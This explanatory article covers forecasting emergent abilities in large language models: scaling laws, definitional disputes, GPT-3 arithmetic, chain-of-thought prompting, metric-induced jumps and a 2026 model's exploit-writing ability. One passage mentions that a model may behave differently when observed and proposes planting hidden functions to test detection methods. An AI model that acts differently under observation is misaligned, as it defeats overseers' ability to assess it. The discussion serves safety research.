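# Forecasting emergent capabilities in large language models

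## What is an emergent capability, and what is there to forecast?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. An emergent capability, as the term is now usually used, is an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Developers can predict quite accurately how good a planned model will be at guessing the next word, but they have repeatedly failed to predict what it will be able to do as a result. The standard early example is arithmetic in GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. Forecasters try to close this gap by finding untested abilities in finished models, or by predicting the abilities of models that are still in training or don't exist yet.

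### Training, loss and scale

A language model is a very long mathematical function whose parameters, or weights, start out as random numbers. Developers cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Loss is the average of these penalties, and pre-training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The model's abilities are by-products of learning to predict text, since developers don't enter facts or rules of grammar by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes these abilities in an explainer as "discovered, not designed".

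After pre-training, developers usually train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributed GPT-4's exam results mostly to pre-training, because the model did equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after this further training. The same may not be true of newer "reasoning" models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) links these models' ability to reason step by step to large-scale reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes) and to search while the model is answering. Formulas about pre-training therefore cover only part of what makes a current model capable.

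Scale means the size of the training effort. Researchers measure it in parameters ($N$), in tokens of training data ($D$), or in compute ($C$), the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which comes to roughly $6ND$. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or sometimes a test score, as a function of scale. The simplest one for loss is

$$L(C) = L_0 + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $L(C)$ is the loss that a well-run training effort reaches with compute $C$. The constant $L_0$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, since text is never wholly predictable. The positive numbers $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to smaller models: $a$ sets the size of the removable part, $b$ how fast it shrinks.

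*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent $b$ from the most widely used law relating loss to parameters and data, which in simpler notation is $L(N,D) = L_0 + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$. With compute fixed, a bigger model must see less data, so the developer has to choose how to balance the two. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best balance, at which the two fractions stay in constant proportion as the budget grows and both fall as $C^{-b}$, with $b = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If both exponents were 0.3, $b$ would be 0.15, and ten times the compute would remove about 29 per cent of the removable loss.

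Such fits can predict the loss of much larger runs. OpenAI fitted a law of this form to runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the law to predict the model's final loss on a body of internal code with high accuracy. But the law describes only well-tuned runs. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried just 4 combinations of training settings per model size, they found no law in their small models. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one.

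### From loss to tasks

Researchers commonly use few-shot prompting to test whether a model can do a task. They put a few solved examples in the model's input, add an unsolved one, and score the continuation, all without changing the model's weights.

A smooth loss curve does not show how such a test will go, because loss is an average over all the text and a task is only a tiny part of it. Suppose that the digits of three-digit sums make up one token in a million. If the probability a model gives the right digit rises from one in ten to nearly one, its loss on each of those tokens falls by about 2.3 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000023, which is too little to see on the loss curve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are predictable but individual days are much less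 so.

Individual tasks also don't all improve steadily with the average, even at different rates. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell in 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the rest, scores fell, rose and fell again, jumped, scattered, or showed no trend. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, a finding on which the 2026 study relies. Loss may well determine what a model can do, but the loss value alone doesn't show which abilities the model has.

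### The definition, and three things people mean by the word

Most later work takes its definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", through a blog post by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt. On a graph of score against training compute, the score for an emergent ability stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it.

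One of their cases is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes, around 5·10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5·10^24 FLOP without the architectural changes they had proposed, so a forecast that assumed performance would stay flat would have been wrong.

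CSET points out that the definition leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, though both matter to the paper's claims. "Larger" also has to mean larger within a family of models, because PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Those tasks come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, therefore includes the sequence of models, the distribution of test questions and the scoring rule in its definition of an ability. Some researchers hold that the scoring rule produces the jumps in performance.

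People also use "emergent" in other senses. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, counted at least four uses of the word, one of which (whatever a model picked up from its training data) amounts to "learned". Three senses matter for forecasting: an ability that rises sharply with scale, one nobody foresaw, and one nobody trained for. These often occur together, so writers conflate them, but each can occur without the others.

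- **Sharp, though trained for.** Wei and colleagues list eight-digit addition with a "scratchpad", where developers fine-tuned models to write out the intermediate steps. The scratchpad helped only from about 40 million parameters upwards. The developers were training for precisely this.
- **Unforeseen, with no change of scale.** After the release of one image-generating system, users found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (the name of a video-game graphics program) to a request markedly improved the pictures. The model was the same size as the day before.
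- **Untrained, yet gradual.** Ganguli and colleagues found that language models became steadily more usable as simple recommendation systems as they grew, with very little explicit training data for the purpose.

"Untrained" is the hardest of these to establish. Rogers and Luccioni argue that proving it requires showing that nothing in the training text could have taught the ability, and no method exists for searching the text that thoroughly. "Unforeseen" is easy to establish but depends on whose expectations are used, and they say this definition makes training a model a very expensive way to discover what is on the Web. It seems best to keep "emergent" for Wei and colleagues' sense and to write "sharp", "unforeseen" or "untrained" when one of those is meant.

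### The objection from complexity science

The word "emergence" came from the study of complex systems, and some people in that field think language-model researchers have misused it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that very few of the phenomena called emergent have much to do with any technical sense of the word, and that "learning" or "compression" would usually be adequate.

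For them, a system shows emergence when a new and much shorter description of it becomes possible and still predicts what the system will do. The model case is fluid dynamics, where an engineer can predict a flow from bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking every molecule's position. The change need not be abrupt, and whether it is surprising doesn't matter. Abruptness isn't sufficient either, since a computer program that fails until someone adds its last loop goes from failure to success in one step, and nobody would call that emergence.

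They think the claim is harder to support for language models, because training shapes every weight individually from a huge body of human knowledge. They call this "knowledge-in" and contrast it with the "knowledge-out" of physics, where complex order arises from simple parts under simple rules. If training has in effect programmed an ability into the network, a good score shows only that the programming worked. They would therefore require researchers to look inside the network and identify coarse-grained variables, meaning a small number of internal quantities that explain and predict the behaviour without reference to individual weights. Their closest candidates include a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a compact internal representation of the board. They are cautious even about this example, because another study described the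 same internals as a large bag of rules of thumb.

This is hard to fault as a point about explanation, because a jump in a score is no evidence about what changed inside the network. But learning that an ability would not count as emergent does not help a developer who cannot tell whether the next model will be able to exploit software flaws. If anyone could meet the demand, forecasters would benefit, because they could track an internal quantity during training and use it to predict behaviour. But Krakauer and colleagues themselves say that no theory yet separates the tasks that need only a larger network from those that need a reorganised one.

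### The research problem as posed in 2021

A year before Wei and colleagues' paper, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) framed the matter as a safety problem in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. A model is easier to make safe when people know what it can do. Knowing this was trivial for early networks, since a network trained on images of handwritten digits can do little except classify them. It was no longer trivial for large models, and they called for several lines of work.

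One was for large research groups to screen their models for many abilities that nobody had yet observed, especially hazardous ones, using a growing collection of tests. Examples included running malicious code and writing convincing but false text. Another was to develop tools to anticipate unexpected jumps and methods to extrapolate the abilities of future models. The most ambitious was to predict a model's capabilities from its weights alone, which might reveal latent capabilities, those that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompts. They also wanted proof that methods for detecting such capabilities work, and suggested testing them by deliberately planting hidden functions in models.

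They argue for looking at weights partly because a system may come to behave differently when observed, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Screening is also limited because someone has to think of an ability before testing for it. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes predicting which abilities a model of a given size will develop from predicting the full set that such models could ever develop, which may have no bound. Nearly all forecasting methods make predictions about a task that someone has already named, and very few identify the task themselves.

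### Three forecasting targets

What a forecaster can use depends on whether the model exists.

**An untested ability of a finished model.** The tester has the model and can run it on as many inputs as the budget allows. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is inconclusive because another prompt might have worked. The tester's other options depend on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a given input) and the gradients (how the loss would change with each weight). White-box access also lets the auditor fine-tune the model. The paper classes access to documents and training data separately, as "outside-the-box",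 but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure and source code as white-box.

A tester who has a model's weights can also try static weight analysis, which means predicting what the model does without running it on any input. *Weight Oracles* (2026) presents this as an advantage because methods that study a model's response to an input can expose a hidden behaviour only if the tester knows which input to try. In 2020 Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of trained networks from simple statistics of their weights, accounting for at least 98 per cent of the variation. *WeightBench* (2026) sets AI agents diagnostic tasks in which they are not allowed to run the model. Predicting one known score across many networks is still far from discovering an ability that nobody has listed.

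A forecast can target **an ability that will appear later in a training run**. The developer cannot yet test the later checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point of its training), but can test every checkpoint so far, examine its internals and look for a trend. The developer usually also knows what data are still to come. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) observes that most work that predicts properties from weights ignores this history and considers only a network's current state. Its own method predicts the future performance of many parallel runs to decide which ones should get more compute, but that performance is a number the developer already measures. When an ability is still at chance, the developer has less evidence to forecast from, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite cases in which a network's training loss held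 steady while its test score climbed from chance to perfect.

One target for forecasting is **an ability of a larger model that has not yet been trained**. Since that model can't be tested or inspected, the evidence comes from smaller models built to the same recipe, a fitted loss law, and the published scores of other developers' models. The published scores help with a weakness in the early evidence. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) points out that with only about five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep curve can look like a break. With more models, Ruan and colleagues saw smooth S-shaped curves in tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, and could often use models that scored only slightly above random to forecast where scores would climb. This method requires some scores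 above chance, because scores at chance show no trend to extend.

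## Which abilities appeared unexpectedly?

Developers had little or no trend to extrapolate for most of the abilities that later surprised them. Researchers had usually written a test for the ability and seen small models fail it, but they had no good reason to expect a larger model to pass.

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

OpenAI trained eight models to much the same recipe, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and "GPT-3" usually means the largest. Its paper on them, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), includes ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. Eight of them cover addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two, three, four or five digits, in plain questions such as "What is 6209 minus 3365?". Another covers two-digit multiplication, and the last combines two operations on single-digit numbers, as in 6+(4×8). An answer counted only if it was exactly right.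 These are the percentages of right answers when the prompt contained 50 solved examples:

| Model size | 2-digit + | 2-digit − | 3-digit + | 3-digit − | 4-digit + | 4-digit − | 5-digit + | 5-digit − | 2-digit × | Two operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| 350M | 4.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.90 | 2.15 |
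| 760M | 3.50 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.70 | 3.90 |
| 1.3B | 4.50 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.85 | 5.75 |
| 2.7B | 8.90 | 7.35 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 6.20 |
| 6.7B | 11.9 | 13.6 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.10 | 7.60 |
| 13B | 55.5 | 52.4 | 8.40 | 9.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 7.05 | 9.95 |
| 175B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 80.4 | 94.2 | 25.5 | 26.8 | 9.30 | 9.90 | 29.2 | 21.3 |

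The score on three-digit subtraction rose from 9.2 per cent at 13 billion parameters to 94.2 per cent at 175 billion. Scores on easier problems began to rise at smaller model sizes, and the 13-billion-parameter model got about half of the two-digit problems right. On five-digit problems, none of the seven smaller models got more than one answer right, while the largest got nearly 10 per cent right.

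Some of the abruptness comes from the choice of models. Each model up to 13 billion parameters was less than three times the size of the one before it, but the last was more than thirteen times larger. Nobody can tell from these scores whether a model with 50 billion parameters would have scored halfway between the last two. The all-or-nothing scoring may also exaggerate the jump, since *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that GPT-3 models' loss on the correct arithmetic answer improved smoothly with size.

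Three-digit subtraction also improved slightly across the smaller models. Converted from percentages to right answers out of 2,000, the six smallest models scored 1, 2, 3, 7, 13 and 21, and the next two scored 184 and 1,884. The trend is clear in hindsight, but someone who extended the first six numbers would have expected perhaps 40 right answers from the 13-billion-parameter model, which got 184.

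The number of examples in the prompt also affects where the jump falls. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 per cent with 50 examples, 73.0 with one and 15.4 with none. The largest rise with one example was between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, from 19.6 to 73.0 per cent, while with none it was between 13 and 175 billion, from 15.4 to 76.9.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit test problems, written with symbols or in words. It found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation. This is weaker evidence, because a model that had memorised only single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake.

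Searching the training text for exact problems also doesn't establish whether GPT-3 memorized answers or learned to calculate. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of experiments on language models, reports that accuracy at arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers occur in training text. GPT-3 did poorly on most large numbers but could add 12345678 and 87654321, a sum that probably appears often. It seems to have learned something between a table of memorized answers and the method taught in school.

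This also limits the claim that nobody taught GPT-3 arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that it had no explicit arithmetic supervision, meaning that the developers gave it no set of sums to learn and no training objective specific to arithmetic. But web text contains plenty of worked sums, and predicting their digits correctly lowered the model's loss during training.

Hendrycks and colleagues use arithmetic to illustrate abilities that a model's designers do not at first realise it has. But someone at OpenAI wrote ten arithmetic tests, so they had considered that the model might be able to do arithmetic. They had no good way to predict how high the scores would be, and nobody seems to have published a forecast.

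Models much smaller than GPT-3 can now do simple arithmetic reliably. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on simple addition and subtraction, and all of them got at least 98.5 per cent right. None had been fine-tuned for arithmetic or for following instructions. But parameter counts make the change look bigger than it is. Meta trained one of the three, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, that took roughly 7·10^23 FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's training compute. A model a twentieth of GPT-3's size can do arithmetic reliably, but it's not clear that training one takes less computation.

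### The catalogue of 2022

In a 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues listed 23 cases from published work, including some of their own, and gave the model and training compute at which each ability first appeared. The models include DeepMind's Gopher and Google's FLAN and LaMDA.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1B | 1.3·10^22 |
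| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13B | 2.3·10^22 |
| Following instructions, after fine-tuning | FLAN | 68B | 1.3·10^23 |
| Judging whether its own answer is right | Anthropic model | 52B | 2.6·10^23 |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1·10^23 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1·10^23 |
| Applying concepts such as compass directions to a grid drawn in text | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1·10^23 |
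| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280B | 5.0·10^23 |

These thresholds depend on the model and the test as much as on the ability. On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, GPT-3's score rose from near zero at about 2·10^22 FLOP, while LaMDA's did not rise until 10^23. No GPT-3 model beat chance on TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen specifically to trip up GPT-3 models, but the largest Gopher model beat chance by more than 20 points. Wei and colleagues warn that an ability's threshold is not fixed and that better training data could lower it.

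The often-cited count of 137 emergent abilities comes from a blog post by Wei, the paper's first author, not from the paper itself. The post, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, lists 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, 51 from MMLU, 7 single tasks from other papers and 12 techniques that work only in large models.

The numbers add up to 137, but there were far fewer separate surprises. The 51 MMLU entries are exam subjects in one multiple-choice format, from marketing to virology, and 44 of them are listed under a single model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The only smaller Chinchilla on the list has 7 billion parameters, so each of those 44 abilities could have appeared anywhere between the two sizes. Three of the BIG-Bench tasks are listed under the smallest version of PaLM, so the models that failed at them must come from other families. Under the stricter reading of the definition,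 which compares models only within a family, there is no evidence that those three abilities are emergent.

The rise in these cases was unexpected to anyone who forecast by extending the scores of smaller models. Wei and colleagues collected the cases afterwards, so we can't tell from their catalogue how a more careful forecaster would have done. They expected the next emergent abilities to come from tasks that no model could yet do, and pointed to dozens in BIG-Bench on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still scored around chance. But they didn't say which tasks would come first, or at what scale.

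### Chain-of-thought prompting

Some entries in the catalogue are techniques rather than tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting, which several groups developed in 2021 and 2022, is the best known. Its prompts include solved examples that show the working as well as the answer, and the model then writes out its own working before answering.

Chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems in the LaMDA family only from about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, at 68 billion parameters. On StrategyQA, whose questions take several unstated steps to answer, it began to help PaLM at 62 billion parameters. Variants of the technique had similar thresholds. Taking a majority vote over several chains of reasoning helped LaMDA from 68 billion parameters, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the question worked for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

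As a partial explanation, Wei and colleagues suggest that a network may need on the order of $l$ layers to solve a problem with $l$ sequential steps in one pass. Writing the steps down avoids this limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. A model that gets the individual steps wrong gains little from writing them down, which may be why small models didn't benefit.

Chain-of-thought prompting surprised researchers who test ideas on a small model first, which is sensible and takes less compute. On an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA, they would have concluded that the technique was useless. Nobody seems to have forecast that it would work on larger models.

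A technique that fails in small models of one kind may work in small models of another. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions hurt the performance of Google's models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but improved it in models with around 100 billion. Shortly afterwards, Sanh and colleagues trained smaller models with a different architecture to follow instructions. The supposed size threshold for this ability therefore depended partly on how Google built and trained its models.

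### A phrase that improved pictures

Chain-of-thought prompting needed both a large model and someone to think of it, whereas the phrase "generated by Unreal Engine" worked with an existing model once someone thought to try it. That model was CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. Users paired CLIP with separate image generators and adjusted the picture until it scored highly for the text they had typed. Some time after the release, they found that adding the phrase to their text made the pictures much better. A likely reason is that online captions that mention a video-game engine tend to accompany sharp, detailed images.

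The evidence is weaker than for arithmetic, because Hendrycks and colleagues rely on an account of the users' work and report no measurement of the improvement. If the account is right, the model could already be steered towards better pictures on the day of its release, but neither the developers nor the first users knew. Nobody had forecast this, and a forecast based on scale could not have helped because the model had not changed. OpenAI could have found the phrase beforehand only by trying a great many others, or by thinking hard about which captions accompany good pictures.

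### Cyber abilities in 2026

Both of these prompting discoveries made models better at harmless tasks. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, but gave access only to selected organisations because of abilities it said it had not trained for. The system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, describes a striking leap over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks.

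The abilities that worried the company involved software flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's skill at developing exploits (working attacks that use a flaw) a "step-change" over earlier frontier models. They were more worried about its ability to turn a flaw into a building block for an attack, and then join several blocks into a complete attack, than about its ability to find complex flaws.

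Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have its cybersecurity abilities. The team described them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The same improvements make the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

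*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own. A company can refrain from training a model to write exploits and still train it on bug-fixing, or on text that includes decades of published security research. Much of exploit-writing is programming and debugging, and Anthropic plainly trained the model on both. Like GPT-3's arithmetic, exploit-writing was not a training target, but training covered much of what it requires.

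The AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, also found Mythos Preview a step up, but these abilities were already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers told it to attack and gave it network access. Someone who had followed the institute's tests would have expected a better model, though perhaps not one this much better.

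The system card also reports that Anthropic's own measure of general capability has recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analyst places the bend in the trend. A straight line fitted to the older models would therefore have predicted too little improvement. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model this capable. Nobody appears to have published a forecast that the jump in exploit-writing would come with this model.

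### Sharp, gradual and hidden

In each of these cases, the training data contained relevant material, such as sums, exam topics, captions or code. The developers did not foresee how much a model would learn to do with it, or which prompts would elicit the ability.

These abilities seem to have improved in quite different ways. Three-digit arithmetic improved sharply with model size, at least across the sizes OpenAI trained. Performance can also rise sharply within a single training run, as when small networks go from guessing to near-perfect scores on modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock). Cyber ability had been climbing for years before it jumped.

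Other abilities improve gradually while the number of right answers barely changes. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* describes a test in which OpenAI asked GPT-3 models of increasing size to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave almost no probability to the right names. Mid-sized models favoured George Washington for both, so they had learned that the question was about presidents but not the difference between "first" and "second". Only even larger models got both right. On the second president alone, the mid-sized models would have scored no better than the smallest, although they had learned half of what the question required.

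For a forecaster, these differences matter more than whether an ability deserves to be called emergent. Past scores would have been a fair guide to the direction of cyber ability, but a poor one to three-digit subtraction until the 13-billion-parameter model. They would have been no help with the Unreal Engine phrase, because that ability appeared only when somebody typed the phrase.

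## Are the jumps real, or made by the scoring?

GPT-3's leap in three-digit subtraction looks sudden partly because an answer with one wrong digit scored zero. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue more generally that many reported jumps come from the metric, the rule for scoring a model's outputs, while the model's accuracy on each token improves smoothly. If so, a forecaster with a better metric could have predicted those abilities. Later experiments support the argument for some tasks and count against it for others.

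### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, for instance as

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

with positive constants $c$ and $\alpha$. The model's chance of getting a single token right is then $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which climbs smoothly towards 1. Now let the metric be exact match, which counts an answer only if all $k$ of its tokens are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the score is about $p^k$. For a five-token answer this gives:

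| Chance of getting one token right ($p$) | Loss per token | Exact match ($p^5$) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

The last column approximates token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. It falls in direct proportion to the error rate. Exact match stays near zero until $p$ reaches about one half and then rises sharply. For longer answers, the rise starts at a higher $p$. With a 100-token answer, exact match is 0.003 per cent at a $p$ of 0.9 and 37 per cent at a $p$ of 0.99.

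Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way, because each question is usually graded 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If that probability rises from 0.24 to 0.26 on a four-option question, with the other three options sharing the rest equally, the grade changes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats this as a smooth hidden score crossing a threshold. For the score on a whole test to jump, though, many questions have to cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

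Small tests and wide gaps between model sizes, as in the GPT-3 series, make jumps look sharper. A model that gets each token right with probability $p = 0.2$ gets a five-token answer right on average once in 3,125 attempts, so it would score zero on a 2,000-problem test about half the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes on different tokens are not independent. This matters little, because clustered mistakes change the shape of the curve but still leave exact match below $p$. Their argument depends more on the assumption that $p$ rises smoothly on the task in question. Scaling laws establish smoothness only for the average over all text, so researchers have to check the assumption for each task.

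### Three tests of the argument

For the first check, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. On exact match, performance jumped as model size increased for answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^k$ predicts.

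Four models are limited evidence that a curve is smooth, especially when the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The extra test problems are better evidence, because the small models showed some ability on them under the original metric.

Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed published results on BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if the model and the task caused a jump, it should appear under every reasonable metric. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. Over 92 per cent of the BIG-Bench cases in Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, though this is partly because BIG-Bench uses those two so often. They also warned that some apparent jumps could arise by chance, since at least 220 tasks, some 40 metrics and some 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations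 to search.

The survey used a formula to find possible jumps automatically. It divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get only 8.5, which is below the survey's cut-off, although the step from 20 to 90 is plainly a jump. GPT-3's three-digit subtraction gets about 314, largely because OpenAI trained so many small models that scored close to zero. The result depends partly on how many small models a developer trained, and a count based on the formula could miss real jumps.

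In a related check, tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under the multiple-choice grade were scored again with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer, so lower is better.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of none reported before. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single characters, but abruptly when an answer counted only if several characters in a row were right. These results show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but not that metrics caused the jumps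 reported in language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues deny in their paper that they are claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, but the publicity was less careful. In an article by Stanford's artificial intelligence institute, HAI, Schaeffer says the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". CSET reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives then wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had debunked Wei and colleagues' paper. But Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing metrics could make a build-up of small improvements look like emergence.

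### When only the whole answer counts

One reply is that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones people care about. CSET points out that a model that can almost do a task may be hardly more useful than one that can't do it at all. For example, an exploit that is 95 per cent correct doesn't work. Schaeffer and colleagues can accept this, because they can also use their formula to forecast all-or-nothing scores, by predicting $p$ from small models and raising it to the power $k$. But small errors in $p$ grow quickly when answers are long. For a 100-token answer, a forecaster who predicts a $p$ of 0.99 when it is really 0.98 will forecast a score of 37 per cent when the true score is 13 per cent.

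CSET also objects that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps. A curve found afterwards shows that someone could have forecast the ability with the right metric, but a real forecaster has to choose the metric beforehand. For sums, counting wrong digits is an obvious choice. CSET contrasts this with a RAND Corporation experiment in which researchers scored plans for biological attacks. Teams spent hundreds of hours writing the plans, some with a language model's help and some without. It is hard to think of a metric on which small models would improve steadily and that would predict when such help becomes significant.

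Partial credit can also reward skills other than the one being tested. A model that learns how many digits a sum should have, or guesses the leading digit well, will improve on token edit distance even if it hasn't learned to carry. Its smooth curve may then reflect several skills, with carrying learned late.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on two exam tests did not improve smoothly even with continuous metrics, which suggests that the choice of metric doesn't fully explain the jumps. They compared models by pre-training loss instead of size, partly because LLaMA with 13 billion parameters had outscored the largest GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions with less compute.

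In one study, researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on it. On each test, the three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, so models with equal loss did about equally well regardless of size. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

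Du and colleagues found that scores rose steadily from the start on eight of the tests, including trivia, reading comprehension and common sense. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss had dropped to about 2.2, then climbed gradually as it fell further. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Although these scores didn't jump suddenly, extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would still have failed to predict their rise.

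To see whether the metric caused the flat part, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability the model gave to the right option. That probability also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this wasn't real progress. On a four-option test, a model can improve its Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 by switching from always answering A with full confidence to giving every option 25 per cent, without learning anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 counts as progress, and the models reached that only once their loss was below the threshold.

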